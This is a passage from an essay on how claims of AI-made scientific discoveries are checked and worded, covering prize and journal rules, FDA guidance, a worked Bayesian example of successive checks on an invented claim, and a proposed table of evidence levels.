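The Clay Mathematics Institute allows time for mistakes to be found before it awards a Millennium Prize. Under rules adopted in 2018, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Two years is not always enough. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody noticed the error until Percy Heawood found it in 1890. The proof checker Lean would have caught Kempe's error at once, but the wait is still useful for machine-checked proofs because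 it gives specialists time to argue about whether the theorem answers the original question.

*The Siren Call* applies the *Annals of Mathematics* rule for computer-assisted proofs to OpenAI's paper. The journal will consider such proofs of exceptionally important theorems if referees check the human part in the traditional way and an interested person can readily check that the code does what its authors claim. The rule applies regardless of who wrote the paper, and it does not allow a machine check to replace refereeing. OpenAI's 166 pages would therefore need human referees, even though a model wrote them.

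In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration ties the amount of evidence an AI model needs to the harm an error could do. The guidance covers models that companies use to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first defines the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the risk, based on how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The greater the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is credible for that role.

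In one FDA example, a model decides which trial participants can go home instead of staying under observation after taking a drug with a potentially fatal side effect. The decision depends on the model alone and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks how full vials are, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of them, which lowers the risk. The guidance does not cover drug discovery, so it would not apply to Robin's choice of ripasudil. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even when final.

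Most journal and conference rules on AI use are meant to keep authors accountable. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for everything in their papers. The *Nature* journals do not accept a language model as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. With these rules, readers know whom to ask if something is wrong, but a paper can follow all of them and still make a false claim.

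### Proposals for AI discoveries

Researchers have also proposed standards specifically for AI's discoveries. Several would reject bad claims automatically, before an expert spends time on them. Cornelio and colleagues compare the danger of such claims to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when navigation software treated thruster data in imperial units as metric. A program can easily check the units in an AI's formula, and it can sometimes check much more. For example, a system called AI-Descartes generates formulas from data and then uses a theorem prover to test whether they follow from known theory.

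This check works only where scientists have agreed on the theory and written it down precisely, and Cornelio and colleagues acknowledge that the natural sciences have no common set of axioms. The check would also reject a true claim that contradicts accepted theory. For example, a prover given only Newton's laws would have rejected the correct formula for Mercury's orbit. Developers should examine a conflict with theory more closely, since it could be an error or a major discovery.

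*When AI Does Science*, the audit of Kosmos, gives a four-step checklist that can be used without a complete theory: state the claim so that it could fail, choose a test that addresses it directly, simulate what chance would produce, and classify the claim as supported, refuted or inconclusive. The "inconclusive" option is valuable because a small study often cannot settle a question. Setting the threshold comes last in the checklist, but an auditor should do it before seeing any results.

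*AI做出的科学发现，谁来证明它是对的？* (DeepTech, 2026) reports that the materials scientist Tong Xie proposed three rules at a conference in Shanghai in September 2026, after discussing the dispute over A-Lab's materials. He said researchers should set the criteria before the experiment, use one model to generate claims and another, in a separate environment, to verify them, and repeat the work in different laboratories. His own team is running the same chemistry experiments with laboratories in five countries to find out whether failures come from the model or from local conditions. Another speaker works on materials for nuclear reactors, where a single radiation test can take years. This speaker will not start a test unless the model's prediction comes with an uncertainty estimate and the temperatures and radiation doses for which it holds.

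Mossel wants companies to publish their models, training data and prompts. He also asks for a comparison with what the same researchers could have achieved without the AI but with the same resources, including the money spent on computing. Almost nobody provides this. The comparison matters for judging whether AI speeds up science, but not for judging whether a particular drug works. Mossel also notes that even the original team may be unable to repeat its run after a model update. Companies could reduce this problem by keeping an unchanged copy of any model used to make a claimed discovery and letting outside examiners use it.

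A log of prompts does not by itself show how much people contributed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls for a record of who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, fixed failures, chose the analysis and interpreted the result. It also proposes weighting these contributions by importance, since supplying the decisive idea matters more than replacing a bottle of reagent.

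Mathematicians have made similar demands. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* holds that named authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Credit and responsibility would stay with people even if a model had written the whole proof. A person who signs such a proof without understanding it can still take responsibility for having checked the formal statement and run the checkers. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, discusses several of the declaration's 23 recommendations, including that every paper have a section disclosing the tools and computing resources used.

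### One invented claim, from 2% to 95%

Suppose an AI scientist searches public data and claims that blocking a certain enzyme makes human liver cells store at least 30% less fat. Similar claims from this system have been true 2% of the time, so the odds that this one is true start at 1 to 49. The claim then passes an audit, a blinded experiment with controls, and a replication by another laboratory. Every pass rate in the table is an assumption.

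| Check | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Audit | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| Controlled experiment | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64 to 49 | 57% |
| Independent replication | 80% | 5% | 16 | 1,024 to 49 | 95% |

After a careful audit, the claim is still probably false, and after a successful experiment it is only slightly more likely to be true than false. The final probability depends heavily on what share of such claims are true to begin with. If only 0.5% were true, the same three checks would raise the probability that this claim is true to 84%, and if 10% were true, they would raise it to 99%.

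Checking this strictly also rejects true claims. Of 1,000 such claims, 20 are true, and only about ten of these pass all three checks, along with half a false claim on average. One failed check is therefore not enough reason to drop a claim. If the replication fails, the odds are multiplied by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and the probability drops from 57% to 22%. That is still eleven times the starting probability, so it may be worth finding out why the laboratories disagree.

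The calculation assumes that errors in the experiment and the replication are independent. They would not be if both laboratories measured fat with the same glowing dye, and some enzyme blockers dimmed the dye without removing any fat. If this dimming explained half of the false claims that passed the experiment, that half would pass the replication too, and each of the rest would have a 5% chance of passing. A false claim that passed the experiment would then have a 52.5% chance of passing again, so the replication's likelihood ratio would be 0.8 ÷ 0.525, or about 1.5. The probability after all three checks would be 67% instead of 95%. Even if the dye explained only a tenth of the false passes, the probability would be 88%.

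Repeating the experiment in a third laboratory with the same dye would hardly help. If that laboratory instead extracts the fat from the cells and weighs it, a supporting result with a ratio of 16 raises the probability from 67% to 97%. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers report what differed between two checks, such as the data, instrument, protocol, analysis, institution or family of AI models, instead of only counting the checks.

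### Matching the wording to the evidence

A team with limited evidence can often make a true statement by claiming less. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) narrows the claim that Sakana's AI Scientist performs scientific discovery autonomously to what the evidence supports: the system automates much of the work of producing machine-learning papers, and under restricted conditions some of these can reach workshop standard. According to DeepTech, A-Lab's researchers also narrowed their claims in early 2026. They removed cases that had not held up under human analysis, and now describe the materials as new to the prediction platform but not necessarily to science.

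*Discovery Foundation Models* proposes that AI systems give each claim a status, ranging from speculative to independently replicated, with support from observation or a limited intervention in between. It judges novelty, importance and validity separately, because a claim can be true but already known. An announcement can probably use just three levels, which are hypothesis, supported finding and confirmed discovery. The invented claim about liver fat would be a hypothesis after the audit, a supported finding after the experiment and a confirmed discovery after an independent replication. If the laboratories had shared the faulty dye, the claim would remain a supported finding.

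One project can include claims at different levels. Robin's claim that ripasudil increases phagocytosis in one line of retinal cells is a supported finding, but the claim that it would help patients is a hypothesis.

The table gives the minimum evidence for each level in experimental science. In mathematics, a formal proof can replace the experiment and the replication if specialists have confirmed that the formal statement matches the claim. The last column names the proposal behind each row, and rows marked "judgement" come from none of them. The three levels and the lighter disclosures for a hypothesis are also judgements, since neither Mossel nor Kamitani and Shirakawa vary their demands by level.

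| | Hypothesis | Supported finding | Confirmed discovery | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Names a result that would refute it | Also states the conditions tested | Also states where it may not hold | *When AI Does Science*; *Discovery Foundation Models* |
| Evidence | None beyond the original analysis | Audit, null model for the whole search, and one controlled experiment | Also a prospective confirmation and an independent replication that does not share its main sources of error | *Discovery Foundation Models*; Kamitani and Shirakawa |
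| Probability of being true | Any, with an estimate | Above 50% | At least 95% | Judgement |
| Novelty | "New to us" | Specialist's search of the literature | Search that also covers close variants and combinations | Judgement |
| Runs made | Total number | Number of runs and analyses, and how the team chose what to report | The same, for every stage | Kamitani and Shirakawa |
| Failures | Number of failed runs | Failed runs and experiments | Also failed replications | Mossel |
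| Prompts | Final prompt | All prompts and supplied papers | Full log, including earlier conversations that the system could use | Mossel |
| Human help | Who chose the question | Who made each important decision | The same, with the evidence for it | *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* |
| Conflicts of interest | Who built the system and who paid | Also the auditors' and experimenters' ties to them | Also the replicators' ties | Judgement |
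| Understanding | Optional | Whether anyone can explain the result | The same, with rival explanations | Judgement |
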